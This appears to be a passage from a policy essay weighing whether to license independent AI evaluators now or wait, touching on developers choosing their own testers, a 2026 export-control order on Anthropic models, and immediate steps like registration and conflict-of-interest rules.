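Until licensing rules exist, developers pick their own evaluators and set terms of access that later rules will have to work around. Critics who want to wait usually assume that the delay does little harm. At the 2024 workshop Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, described a practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders now do more of the testing, but the companies still decide which outsiders do it. The Alliance for Secure AI told California's legislators that as systems grow more capable, the lack of testing rules and the lack of rules on who may test "become harder to defend".

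Governments also act while they wait. In 2026 the White House used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone rather than risk a breach. The American Action Forum attributes this to the lack of a clear statute. A trusted evaluator might have given officials grounds for a narrower order, though they might not have listened. Anthropic wanted prototypes before rules in 2024 but now wants the rules.

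A bad licence is hard to withdraw because its holder will defend it and officials who approved a weak evaluator will be slow to admit their mistake. Waiting leaves time to design a better system, which matters a good deal in a field where a test can go out of date within a year.

There is little reason to delay registration, conflict-of-interest rules, security checks or a safe harbour, because none of these depends on better science and a legislature could repeal any of them without much harm. There is more reason to delay a requirement that developers buy evaluations from licensed evaluators. The Business Software Alliance said AI auditing lacked audit standards, rules for auditors' conduct, and resources. Legislators could write the conduct rules and pay for many of the resources next year.
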